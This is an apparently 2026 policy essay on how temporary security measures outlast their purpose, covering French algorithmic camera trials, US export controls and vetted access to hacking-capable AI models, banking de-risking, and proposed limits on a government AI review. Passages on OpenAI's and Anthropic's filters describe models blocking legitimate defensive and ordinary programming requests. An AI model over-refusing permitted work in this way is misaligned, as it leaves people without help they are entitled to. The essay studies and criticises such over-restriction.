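An end date is an even weaker limit if one official can extend it alone. In the United States, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president continues it, and presidents have continued the one over Iran every year since 1979. In *The Emergency Constitution*, Ackerman (2004) thinks the law behind this system needs radical revision. He would let governments take strong measures for a short time but require a larger legislative majority for each extension, rising to 80%. This would help once the shock had faded, but perhaps not before. In November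 2015, France's National Assembly approved the first extension of the country's state of emergency by 551 votes to 6, well above 80%.

The export-control power that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used against Anthropic has a similar history. The previous export law had a sunset clause and lapsed in August 2001. President George W. Bush declared a national emergency over the lapse and kept the export rules in force under a different statute. He and his successors renewed that emergency every year until Congress passed the 2018 law, which does not expire. Exporters therefore followed much the same rules for the 17 years after the previous law lapsed.

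### The Olympic cameras

France has also set several new end dates for a temporary AI measure. In May 2023, ahead of the 2024 Paris Olympics, Parliament let the police and transport operators test algorithmic video surveillance. The software scans camera footage for preset events, such as an abandoned bag or a sudden crowd movement, and alerts a human operator. It may not use facial recognition or other biometric data. The law allowed it only at sports, recreational and cultural events with a risk of terrorism or serious harm, and on the transport serving them. The Constitutional Council upheld the trial, which was to end in March 2025.

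The French Parliament first tried to extend the camera experiment through a bill on transport security. The Constitutional Council struck out the extension on 24 April 2025 because it had not even an indirect link to the original bill, according to La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital-rights group that campaigns against the cameras. By then, the experiment's original end date had passed. The Council objected to how Parliament had added the extension, so Parliament was free to try again.

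It did so in a law for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps, which moved the end date to 31 December 2027. According to an Assemblée nationale document, the same bill made another measure from the 2024 Games permanent, security checks on temporary staff at transport companies.

A real trial should end with a decision based on its results, and the results were poor or unclear. The official evaluation committee was unsure that the software could detect crowd movements. Clubic's *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale* (2026) reports that Stéphane Peu, a member of parliament who examined security at the Games, could cite only one case in which the software had helped, when it found a lost mushroom picker. Supporters of an extension could reply that the test had been too rushed to be fair. Records of the Assemblée nationale law committee show that one member argued this, saying that lack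 of time had affected the choice of software and its settings, so nobody could draw firm conclusions.

That is a reasonable case for one more trial to answer the open questions, but a poor one for using the software in more places before they are answered, as the government then proposed. Public Sénat's *le Sénat prolonge et étend le recours à la vidéosurveillance algorithmique* reports that in the Senate debate in May 2026, the Socialist senator Marie-Pierre de La Gontrie complained that the software failed on crowd movements and weapons and gave uneven results on abandoned objects. She accused the government of making its use permanent by stealth. The interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, called the software indispensable and said it merely helped operators who faced a wall of screens.

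The resulting law of 18 August 2026, known as RIPOST, moved the end date to 31 December 2030. By then the trial will have run for more than seven and a half years, interrupted only by the gap in 2025. That is about four times as long as Parliament first planned. Police can now also use the software in and around buildings and other public places that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence.

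The Constitutional Council approved almost the whole law. Clubic reports that the Council limited permits for permanently threatened sites to three months at a time. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) points out that officials can renew them for as long as the threat lasts. About 17 consecutive permits would therefore cover a building until the end of 2030. The interior minister decides which kinds of places qualify, and lawyers were still waiting for the list in early October.

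La Quadrature du Net also argues that officials interpret the risk very broadly, since they have used the software at Taylor Swift concerts and football matches. The concerts are a weak example, because large crowds are an obvious target and Austrian police foiled a planned attack on Swift's Vienna shows in August 2024. The group's argument about the length of the trial is stronger, because Parliament has already replaced two end dates, which makes the third hard to believe.

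The clearest attempt to use the technology where the danger was absent concerned shoplifting. In February 2026 the National Assembly voted 60 to 13 for a trial in shops, as Boursorama's *L'Assemblée approuve les caméras algorithmiques dans les commerces contre le vol* reports. Like the Olympic law, the bill called the scheme experimental and banned facial recognition, and an amendment gave it the same end date of 2027. The bill's sponsor, Paul Midy, later tried to add the idea to RIPOST, but a joint committee of the two houses dropped it.

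The Olympic law probably made Midy's bill easier to draft, but it did not create the demand. Midy estimated that 2,000 to 3,000 shops were already using such software without permission. According to Boursorama's *Vidéosurveillance et IA, sujet de discorde politique à Aulnay-Sous-Bois*, the town of Aulnay-sous-Bois had used it since 2021, partly to catch people dumping rubbish, but the mayor had to stop in 2023 because the Olympic law did not include his town. In January 2026 the Conseil d'État also ruled against the city of Nice, because no law allowed it to analyze its footage systematically with algorithms. So the exception has grown, but courts have kept cities from treating it as a general permission. The police are also not allowed to use the software at political marches, and nobody reported its use at the protests of 17 October.

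The cameras were a temporary AI measure that outlasted its original purpose, but they are not an example of rules for catastrophic-risk AI spreading. The danger was terrorism, and Parliament let the police use an AI tool without reducing anyone's right to appeal.

### End dates in the US rules for AI

The classified benchmark and the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 have no publicly known end date. An executive order normally stays in force until a president changes or revokes it, as Trump did with Biden's AI order, so this one can continue without a vote in Congress.

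The government has not published the framework, so outsiders don't know whether it contains an end date or a schedule for reassessment. They also don't know whether agencies must check that the review finds real dangers, whether a developer's commitments expire, or whether a model can stop being a covered frontier model once similar models are common. The last question matters because AI capabilities become widely available quickly. By CAISI's assessment, the freely downloadable GLM-5.2 came close to the hacking ability of an American model only about four months older, so a restriction on the American model would by then have protected very little.

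The June controls on Anthropic's models ended after 18 days only because Lutnick chose to lift them. The law set no date by which he had to review them.

A fixed end date would suit some of these rules. Congress could, for example, make a private order like Lutnick's lapse after 60 days unless the department published its reasons. A condition might work better than a date for ending the secrecy of a test result. The NSA could release the result once freely available models had matched the score, since attackers would then learn little from it that they could not find out themselves.

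Either kind of clause would need published information to work well. Congress renewed the business-records power with little trouble while the phone program was secret, and changed it once the program became public. If members voted on the frontier-model framework without knowing how many models the NSA had tested or what it had found, they would have little reason to vote against it.

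## Companies and governments restricting access more than the danger requires

An end date limits how long a restriction lasts, but until then the people who control access may still turn away too many harmless users. They have a reason to, because approving a dangerous user usually has far worse consequences for them than refusing a harmless one. A restriction can therefore spread to harmless users even if its wording and purpose never change.

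### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose one customer in 100,000 would use a service to cause a $100 million loss, which the provider would have to pay for. The provider can't tell which customer it is. The expected loss per customer is

$100,000,000 × 1/100,000 = $1,000.

If the provider earns $200 from each customer, it loses an average of $800 on each one it serves. It therefore does best by refusing everyone, including the 99,999 who are harmless. Serving them all would be profitable only if fewer than one in 500,000 were dangerous, because the expected loss per customer would then be less than the $200 earned.

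A provider that would otherwise refuse everyone may open for business if it can cheaply tell dangerous customers from harmless ones. Suppose a check catches 90% of dangerous customers and wrongly refuses 10% of harmless ones. The expected loss falls to $100 per applicant and average income falls to $180, which leaves $80 to pay for the check. The provider opens if the check costs $30, making $50 per applicant, but still refuses everyone if it costs $100. Even the $30 check turns away about 10,000 harmless people in every 100,000 applicants, for a 90% chance of stopping the one dangerous person among them.

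The provider compares the danger only with its own income, but a fair comparison would also include what customers gain. If each harmless customer gained $2,000 on top of the $200 price, serving one would be worth $2,200 against an expected loss of $1,000, and a provider that refused everyone would be turning away far too many people. If each gained only $500, refusing everyone would be right. If somebody else pays for the harm, the provider has the opposite incentive and would accept too many customers.

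Officials who approve users have an even stronger incentive to restrict access too much. They gain nothing from a correct approval, and a wrong one could end their careers, so almost any risk gives them a reason to refuse unless someone powerful complains.

### How banks dropped whole groups of customers

The closest case researchers have studied is "de-risking" in banking. Laws against money laundering make banks check their customers and report suspicious transactions, and banks that don't comply can face large penalties. In 2012 HSBC agreed to pay US authorities $1.9 billion after its weak controls let Mexican drug cartels launder money. A small company that sends migrants' wages home might bring a bank very little income, so many banks decided that such companies weren't worth the risk and closed their accounts without looking closely at each one.

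In 2013 Barclays told a number of money transfer companies that it would close their accounts. One was Dahabshiil, the largest carrier of remittances to Somalia, which has few ordinary banks. Dahabshiil won a court order that delayed the closure.

Surveys suggest that this was common. In a World Bank survey published in 2015, 28% of money transfer companies and 45% of their agents said they could no longer get banking services. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office estimated that 80% of banks along the southwest border had closed accounts for reasons related to money laundering risk. The Charity & Security Network, an advocacy group, reported in 2017 that two-thirds of American nonprofits working abroad had trouble with banks, though only about 6% had lost an account.

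These surveys mostly record what the affected companies, charities and banks said about themselves, so payment records are stronger evidence. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (2020), by Rice, von Peter and Boar of the Bank for International Settlements, examines banks that pass on payments for foreign banks. The number of these correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, even though the value of payments grew. It fell most in countries with poor governance and weak controls on illicit money. Banks were therefore responding partly to real danger, but a country's average risk is weak evidence of whether a particular charity there is laundering money.

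Customers who are refused access may also struggle to find out why. US law forbids a bank from telling customers that it has reported them as suspicious, so a bank that closes an account after such a report can't fully explain its decision.

### Guidance and profit

Regulators objected fairly early to banks dropping whole classes of customers. In 2014 the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, said that banks should end relationships case by case instead. The FDIC told American banks much the same in 2015 and required its examiners to put any recommendation to close an account in writing. In 2023 the European Banking Authority added that banks should consider limiting an account's features before refusing it, and should tell refused customers where they can complain.

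The guidance seems to have had a limited effect. The US Treasury still considered de-risking a serious problem in 2023, when it published a strategy that Congress had ordered. This is to be expected, because encouraging banks to judge customers individually doesn't make the checks cheaper or reduce the fine for a mistake.

The Treasury also concluded that profitability was the main factor in banks' decisions. This weakens the claim that money laundering rules caused the closures, since a bank may close a small account that barely covers its costs regardless of the rules. But profit and regulation are hard to separate, because the cost of checking a customer reduces the profit from that customer. An account that earns $500 a year before checks loses money if the checks cost $700. Nobody has a reliable figure for how many closures would have happened without the rules.

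### Vetted access to AI models

AI companies faced a similar choice in 2026 over models that can find and exploit software flaws. Security staff need such models to protect networks, but attackers can use them to break in.

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos and limited access to the US government and a few dozen security vendors and technology companies through Project Glasswing, according to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq. On 30 April, the administration told Anthropic it opposed extending access to about 70 more organizations, according to press reports summarized in AI Law Wiki's *News-White-House-Opposes-Anthropic-Mythos-2026* (2026).

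OpenAI launched its own program, Daybreak, in May. OpenAI's ordinary models filter out most cybersecurity requests, and Daybreak removes many of those filters for approved users (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program*, 2026). Since August it has had two levels. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as analyzing malicious software, and Daybreak Red covers riskier work such as writing exploits to test a client's defenses.

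OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% for ordinary users and 2% for Blue users, while the specialized model reserved for Red users completed 95%. Most of the public has no good reason to make such requests, so a low rate doesn't prove that OpenAI refuses too much. But OpenAI admits that its default filters can block legitimate defensive work.

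Anthropic's filters have made similar mistakes. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude in April about new configuration options in git, a program that tracks changes to code. The filters blocked the question and referred Helton to a form for requesting an adjustment. This is one person's experience, and neither company has published the share of harmless requests it blocks.

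### The limited release of GPT-5.6

In June the government's role extended to a general-purpose release. OpenAI had planned to offer its GPT-5.6 models to everyone, but on 26 June it released them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says the government had requested this limit. OpenAI called the restriction a "short-term step" and did not want it to become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users who needed them, including defenders.

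The request came from the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, and the first group of partners had 20 members, according to Quartz (2026). Altman told his staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Commerce forced Anthropic's models off the market in June, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The June order therefore didn't start the cooperation, though it may have made refusal look riskier when OpenAI agreed to the request.

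The limits applied to three models: Sol, the strongest; Terra, meant for everyday work; and Luna, the cheapest. OpenAI described Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. If Terra was also no better than GPT-5.5 at hacking, the restriction was a brief case of spread, because it kept customers from a model about as dangerous as one they could already buy.

The evidence doesn't settle whether the restrictions went further than the danger required. OpenAI reported that all three models improved strongly on a test of exploiting software flaws when given more time to reason, so Terra may have been more dangerous than its general ability suggests. OpenAI's statement also doesn't distinguish between the three models, so the government may have been worried only about Sol, and OpenAI may have held back the others for convenience.

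The Center for American Progress cites an 8 July report that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch, less than two weeks after the restricted preview began.

### How the government chose approved users

On the day OpenAI announced its preview, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for an approved list of organizations. The list included more than 100 companies and institutions, among them many Fortune 500 companies and many members of Glasswing, according to a source quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic resumes limited Mythos 5 rollout after US eases restrictions*. John Coleman, a lawyer at the free-speech group FIRE, complained that nobody knew how the government had picked the companies or why it had excluded everyone else. Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers".

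The criteria for access remained secret after Commerce lifted its controls. In August, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reported that roughly 100 organizations had access and that the government had published no rules on who was eligible. De Mooy accepts that governments can reasonably review such models before release, but worries that researchers, small companies and civil society groups will never have enough influence to negotiate access.

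Officials could produce such a list without any favoritism. They already know a good deal about a large bank or software company, so checking it takes little work. A three-person security firm takes more, and few people will notice if it is left out. But the Center for American Progress warns that a secret list could also reward political friends. Outsiders can't tell excessive caution from favoritism without seeing the criteria and at least some of the refusals.

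The government may have taken a larger role in July. CNBC reported that under a new program called Gold Eagle, the White House would choose which partners get new models. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, adds that the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak now needed government approval, though the White House called participation voluntary. These accounts all rest on CNBC's unnamed sources. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that membership in the government's "trusted partner" program was highly sought after in corporate America, but that companies were confused about how the program worked.

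In September the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give their new models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to Britain's AI Security Institute, an official testing body, until US agencies had tested them. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, an American official said this was the policy for every new frontier model.

The danger of the models does not explain that request well. The institute's job is to find dangerous capabilities, and it had already tested OpenAI's Astra before release. OpenAI restricts Astra more tightly than Sol or Luna, since only Daybreak Red users can use it with fewer refusals. Officials may have wanted American agencies to go first. If so, the restriction served national advantage more than safety. It also delayed a second evaluation of the models.

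### Access that became wider

Access to Mythos has expanded a great deal since April. After the controls ended, Glasswing was due to add 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). In October Anthropic replaced its vetting scheme with a three-level one, described in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). An independent researcher with a paid account can now apply for the lowest level, Defense Access, which includes Mythos. The researcher has to describe the work, show a government photo ID and possibly take a selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

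Only organizations can get the higher levels. To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm without recognized accreditation must have been registered for at least a year and have two certified testers and proof of recent work. Each organization can have at most 75 people using that level. The top level, Specialized Access, is for testing systems such as power grids, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant.

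Anthropic's policy is close to the one that follows from the arithmetic. It checks people who want modest permissions lightly and the few who want dangerous ones much more thoroughly, so it no longer has to refuse nearly everyone. It also publishes most of what an applicant needs to prove, which the government didn't do for its June list.

Some of the grounds for refusal still resemble de-risking. Under an October version of its rules, Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that somebody could compel the applicant to share its access. It is also more cautious about companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in some regions. An honest security researcher in an excluded country is in much the same position as the Somali remittance company, because neither can overcome the risk of their group with a good record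 of their own.

### Checks on weaker models and ordinary users

Vetting for cyber work already covers more than the strongest models. Anthropic's earlier scheme applied to Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-sized model, and the larger Opus models, and the new one applies to Sonnet 5.5. This doesn't show that the checks cover harmless models, since a mid-sized model in late 2026 may be better at hacking than the best model of a year earlier. People don't need to apply to use Claude for everyday programming, including reviewing their own code for flaws.

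Identity checks have also become more common outside cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that users may have to verify their identity to use certain capabilities or as part of "routine platform integrity checks". According to *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI requires verification for some models and features, and even companies that want to buy advertising must pass a business check.

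The dangerous models of 2026 probably didn't cause most of these restrictions. In April 2025, a year before Anthropic announced Mythos, OpenAI was already planning to ask organizations for government ID before they could use some of its advanced models (Singh, 2025). Companies often check customers to prevent fraud and comply with the law, and these reasons explain a check on advertisers much better than fear of cyberattacks does.

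The June order may have had one effect on ordinary users. While it was in force, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. In its analysis on Mondaq, the law firm presumes the change was meant to help Anthropic comply. If Anthropic began asking all users for their nationality, a measure against two dangerous models would affect people who only want help with an email. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has done this.

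The résumé firm would probably face only a small burden. It might have to verify its business before it could build on a new OpenAI model, and if it failed verification, it would keep the access it already had. Nothing suggests that a hiring company has to pass the vetting for cyber work or get government approval.

### What a refused user can do

| Type of access | Who decides | What is public | After a refusal |
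|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 list, June 2026 | Commerce Department | No criteria | No published way to appeal |
| GPT-5.6 preview | The government, customer by customer, according to Altman | No criteria | No published way to appeal |
| Claude Defense and Red Team Access | Anthropic | Detailed requirements | Reapply after seven days |
| Claude Specialized Access | Anthropic, with the US government | Requirements for applicants, but not how the government judges them | Reapply after seven days |
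| Daybreak for individuals | OpenAI | Account and identity requirements | Try again only if OpenAI offers another attempt |
| Ordinary identity check on Claude | Anthropic | List of accepted documents | Several attempts, then a help form |

A company doesn't owe its customers the hearing or reasons that a government agency might, but OpenAI's rules were unusually strict at first. In August OpenAI said Daybreak verification "does not support retries or appeals". By late November some applicants could try again, but OpenAI's support staff still couldn't overturn a refusal or explain the checks behind it. In a post on OpenAI's forum titled *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reported that Anthropic had approved them at once, while OpenAI had refused them even though they passed its identity check. Support staff said they had no way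 to escalate the case. The researcher's account is unconfirmed, and the two programs may have had different requirements, which an appeal could easily have established.

Reapplying is also weaker than an appeal. It helps an applicant who forgot a document, but the same company judges the new application. An applicant who doesn't know why they were refused can only guess what to change. An organization left off the June list was in an even weaker position, because Commerce had addressed its letter to Anthropic. De Mooy proposes written reasons, with secret details removed, and an appeal to a different government authority. Her proposal is meant for developers, but refused users would benefit from the same rights.

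Companies are unlikely to offer real appeals because they have almost nothing to gain from them commercially. In the earlier example, the check refused about 10,000 harmless people and had a 90% chance of catching the dangerous one. Admitting everyone it refused would create an expected loss of $90 million, or about $9,000 per person, while each person would bring in only $200. A second review would need about a 98% chance of catching a dangerous person in that group to break even, before counting its own cost. Harmless people have much to gain from an appeal, but a right to one would probably have to come from a regulator.

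## What has stopped or reversed spread

Some special procedures never spread beyond the cases legislators had in mind, and governments have loosened or dropped others. It is hard to tell how common this is, because scholars mostly write about procedures that spread.

### Ten cases out of how many?

Few people would publish an article about a secrecy clause that officials used rarely, and only against the kind of person Congress was worried about. The literature therefore covers many procedures that spread, such as CFIUS reviews and Britain's closed hearings, but leaves out most of those that didn't.

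Suppose researchers know of ten special procedures that spread. If governments created only 12 in the same period, the rate of spread is

10 / 12 ≈ 83%,

and anyone who proposes a new one should expect it to spread. If governments created 200, the rate is

10 / 200 = 5%,

and spread is an unusual failure. The ten cases are the same in both calculations, so studying them more closely can't show which rate is right.

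A fair study would start with a complete list of new rules that withheld evidence, limited access or narrowed appeals because of an exceptional danger. Researchers could compile it by searching the laws of several countries over a set period, such as 1980 to 2005. They should finish the list before looking up what happened to each rule, because otherwise famous rules are more likely to be included. They would then follow every rule for the same length of time and check it against the four conditions for spread. Two people should judge each case separately, since they will often disagree about whether the danger was missing.

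Showing that a procedure has not spread requires a long follow-up. Britain took six years to extend its Northern Irish rule on suspects' silence to England and Wales, so anyone who checked after five years would have concluded that the rule was contained. It is likewise too early to count the AI procedures of 2026 as contained.

Even this study would miss secret rules and informal habits inside agencies, so spread would look rarer than it is. No such study seems to exist, so the cases below show what can limit the spread of a special procedure, but not how often that happens.

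### Encryption exports from 1996 to 2000

The clearest reversal was in US export controls on encryption. During the Cold War, encryption's main users were armies, spies and diplomats, so the State Department licensed its export as it did weapons. By the 1990s ordinary people needed encryption to shop and bank online, but the rules still applied. Companies could easily export mass-market software only if its encryption keys were 40 bits or shorter, so browser makers offered a strong version in the United States and a weak one abroad.

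Officials let an engineer, Philip Karn, export a book containing the source code of several encryption programs, but did not let him export a disk with the same code. Karn sued, but in 1996 a federal judge refused to review the decision because Congress had barred courts from doing so.

The 40-bit limit was also becoming useless. In January 1997 a graduate student, Ian Goldberg, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours on a network of university computers. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key has 2^16, or 65,536, times as many possibilities and would have taken about 26 years at that speed. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

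The government retreated in three steps:

- In late 1996 President Bill Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys.
- In 1998 the government dropped that condition for 56-bit products and let banks and some other businesses abroad have stronger ones.
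- In January 2000 it let companies sell retail products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review.

Economic cost and foreign supply both added to the pressure to loosen US export controls on encryption. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, estimated that the controls would cost the US economy between $35 billion and $96 billion over five years. Such figures were guesses, but more than half the members of the House co-sponsored a bill to loosen the rules. A 1999 study from George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. A buyer who couldn't get an American product could get a German one, so the controls no longer kept strong encryption from anyone determined to have it.

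The third force was litigation. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle without a license. Mark and Scher recount that a district court agreed with him that software could be speech and that the licensing rules restricted it before publication. An appeals panel ruled for Bernstein in May 1999. The White House announced its last big relaxation of the rules that September, and the court then withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. Those judges never ruled, so Bernstein's victory is not a binding precedent.

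The timing suggests that the case contributed to the last step. But the government had already loosened the rules twice before any appeals court ruled, so commercial pressure and foreign supply probably mattered more.

The limit was also public, which helped. De Mooy points out that the government published key lengths in its export rules for encryption but kept its methods of assessment secret. Goldberg could therefore show that a student could break encryption at the official limit in an afternoon. Nobody outside the government could run a similar test of the NSA's threshold for covered frontier models.

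The reversal was limited because the government gave up most of the restrictions but kept the power to impose them. Export licensing was still largely outside ordinary court review when Commerce used it against Anthropic. Unlike the résumé firm, the software industry could also afford to lobby for most of a decade.

### The Alien Terrorist Removal Court

Congress created a special court in 1996 to deport foreigners suspected of terrorism. The government could show classified evidence to a judge without showing it to the suspect, who would normally get an unclassified summary. Critics feared that secret evidence would become routine in deportation cases. In the court's first 25 years, the Justice Department brought no cases there.

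One likely reason is that the court's procedures were too demanding. The attorney general or a deputy had to approve each application, a judge had to approve the summary, and the suspect had a right to a lawyer at public expense. Officials could usually deport the same person for overstaying a visa, without proving anything about terrorism.

Officials were already using secret evidence in ordinary immigration hearings, which offered fewer safeguards. In the late 1990s, they held about two dozen people, most of them Arab or Muslim, partly on the basis of such evidence. One of them, a Palestinian living in New Jersey named Hany Kiareldeen, spent 19 months in detention. He went free after a federal judge ruled in 1999 that the use of secret evidence had violated his right to due process.

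Counting the court as a success would be misleading. It is a contained special procedure on paper, but secrecy was also used elsewhere in the same field. The study described above would therefore have to track the use of secret evidence as well as the law that created the court. The case also suggests that adding safeguards to one procedure does little if officials can choose another without them. For example, even if Congress gave developers a fair hearing under Executive Order 14409, Commerce could still send a private export-control letter.

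### Milner and the personnel exemption

The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold records "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency". Congress meant this exemption for routine matters such as parking and sick leave. In a 1981 case about a surveillance manual for federal agents, the D.C. Circuit stretched it to cover internal documents that could help someone break the law. Other courts followed, and agencies began using it to withhold security information.

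Glen Milner, who lived near a naval base in Washington State, asked the Navy for maps showing how far an explosion at its ammunition depot would reach. The Navy refused, arguing that the maps could help an attacker. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that the exemption the Navy had cited covers only records about matters such as hiring, discipline and pay. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the Navy could classify the maps or ask Congress for a new exemption if the existing ones weren't enough. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented because courts and agencies had relied on the wider reading for 30 years without much trouble.

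The exemption began with harmless records and grew to cover dangerous ones, which is the opposite of the spread considered here, so the case isn't strictly an example of reversal. It does show that a court can return to the words of a law and overturn a stretched reading, even after decades of growth and use.

Congress restored much of the secrecy within a year. It let the Defense Department withhold information about the security of its infrastructure, including explosives safety, if an official finds in writing that the public interest in disclosure does not outweigh the risk. But the department now has to consider the interests of people who live near a depot.

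### Has foreign relations law become more ordinary?

For much of the 20th century, American judges treated foreign affairs as a special field in which the president deserved unusual freedom. *The Normalization of Foreign Relations Law* (Sitaraman and Wuerth, 2015) argues that since the end of the Cold War the Supreme Court has increasingly decided foreign affairs cases by the same methods as domestic ones. In 2006, for example, the Court struck down President Bush's military commissions at Guantánamo Bay because they violated ordinary statutes. In 2012 it told lower courts to decide a passport dispute that they had considered too political for judges. Sitaraman and Wuerth welcome the change and think it should go further.

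Curtis Bradley, another scholar of foreign relations law, replied that they exaggerate both how exceptional the old law was and how far it has changed. Later cases partly support Bradley. In 2015 the Court let the president ignore an act of Congress on how passports describe Jerusalem, because the Constitution gives the president alone the power to recognize foreign governments. In 2018 it upheld President Trump's restrictions on travelers from several mostly Muslim countries after a deferential review of his security reasons.

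The Supreme Court may well have become less deferential on average since the Cold War, but that trend can help only people whose cases reach a judge. It would do little for a company under an export-control order unless Congress changed the law.

### Fallon's regrettable exceptions

Fallon, a constitutional scholar, uses "normalization" for the opposite problem, in which "powers created for emergencies spill over their originally intended banks and become the norm". Bradley (2013) explains and criticizes Fallon's remedy in *Emergency Power and Two-Tiered Legality*.

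Fallon proposes two sets of principles for interpreting presidential power, one for normal times and one for extreme emergencies, when the president could do things that would otherwise be illegal. Gross would have officials openly break the law, but Fallon treats the emergency act as lawful. It is still a "lesser legal evil", and officials should regret it as a decent person regrets breaking a promise in order to save a life. A lawyer who later cited the act in an ordinary case would then be relying on something that everyone regarded as tainted.

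Bradley doubts that presidents feel this kind of regret. Abraham Lincoln regretted the Civil War but didn't think he was doing something legally dirty when he stretched the law to save the Union. Torture fits Fallon's idea better than most emergency measures do, because many people want it banned without exception yet can imagine a case in which they would order it.

Bradley also questions whether emergency precedents spread much. In 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the forced removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast in *Korematsu*, and Justice Robert Jackson warned that the principle would lie about "like a loaded weapon". But the decision became an embarrassment that no president would want to cite. Lincoln did not ask Congress before suspending the right to challenge detention in court, and no later president has tried to suspend it alone, even after the attacks of September 2001.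 In 1981 the Court let the president move billions of dollars in claims against Iran to a tribunal in The Hague, but stressed that its ruling was narrow.

These are useful examples of containment, but Bradley chose them to make a point, just as Gross chose examples of spread. *Korematsu* is also a less settled example. The Supreme Court formally rejected it in the 2018 travel ban case, but Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the majority was repeating *Korematsu*'s logic.

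The two scholars agree most about cases that judges are unlikely to hear. Bradley accepts that government lawyers sometimes stretch precedents in these cases, as when President Barack Obama's lawyers relied on earlier narrow readings of "hostilities" during the bombing of Libya. But he doubts that this gives presidents much extra power, because the real limits are mostly political.

The June order against Anthropic gave other companies a new reason to cooperate, which suggests that a precedent can matter even if nobody cites it in court. Under Fallon's approach, officials would have called the order a regrettable exception based on particular facts. Such a statement would not compromise secrecy or cause delay, but it would not bind later officials.

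### Proposed limits for the AI review

Most proposals for AI therefore rely on firmer rules. De Mooy, for example, asks for a process with limits that a developer, customer or member of Congress can understand.

One way to limit spread is to publish what triggers a review. The NSA would keep its test secret but describe the kinds of capability that lead to a review, the standard of evidence and how its director decides. A developer could then predict before training ends whether its model will need a review. This reveals little to attackers, who already know that governments worry about automated hacking. The greater risk is that developers will design models to fall just short of the trigger. De Mooy warns that a compute threshold is especially easy to evade, because additional training that uses little compute can make a model much more capable, so officials should use any public number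 only to choose which models to look at first.

Another is a deadline after which release is the default. Executive Order 14409 allows a review of up to 30 days, but De Mooy found that the limited release of GPT-5.6 left it unclear when the review period starts, what justifies an extension and what happens when it ends. She would let the developer release the model at the deadline unless the government names a legal power to stop the release and explains why.

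A deadline after which models can be released by default is workable only if the government has enough reviewers. With too few, it can force careless decisions. Suppose three teams each need 30 days to review a model, so together they can review about 36 a year. If developers submit 40, the government has to rush some reviews, let four models be released unreviewed, or use its emergency power more often. Without the default, the queue would grow by four models a year, and harmless models would wait in it.

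Requiring written reasons and allowing appeals would expose some misuse of the power. Officials acting out of anger over a contract would have to give a security reason in writing, which a second authority could test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director currently both sets the standard and decides who meets it. It proposes that research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory check the government's assessments, and that the standards agency NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. It concedes that this would take time and money. The centers don't depend on AI developers for income, but they depend on the Defense Department, so they might be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

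Publishing yearly statistics is the least demanding of these limits. De Mooy wants the government to report how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. If it failed to report, it would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures could end the program unless Congress renewed it.

| Limit | What it would make harder | Cost in secrecy or speed |
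|---|---|---|
| Published trigger | Widening the definition of danger unnoticed | Reveals roughly what the government looks for |
| Deadline with release by default | Temporary restrictions that never end | A slow or understaffed review could miss a danger |
| Written reasons | Using the power for another purpose; withholding results out of habit | Some drafting time, and a risk of revealing evidence |
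| Appeal to another authority | The same misuse, and refusals of harmless users | Days or weeks, and more people who see secrets |
| Yearly statistics | Gradual growth in the number of models covered | Almost none, though small totals could identify a company |
| Constitutional claims | Punishing a company for its views; acting without notice | Months in court, or secret evidence before a judge |

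None of these would do much to stop legislators from copying a secrecy clause into a hiring law. Requiring them to state the danger that justifies each new clause, as California's constitution does for public records, would address that more directly.

### Speech and due process claims

Congress has more difficulty keeping constitutional claims out of court than ordinary ones. Due process protects interests a person already has, so it mattered that Ralls already owned its wind farms. A developer whose model is already on sale has a better claim to a hearing than one still waiting for permission. Mark and Scher think due process would pose little obstacle to licensing AI, but they advise lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

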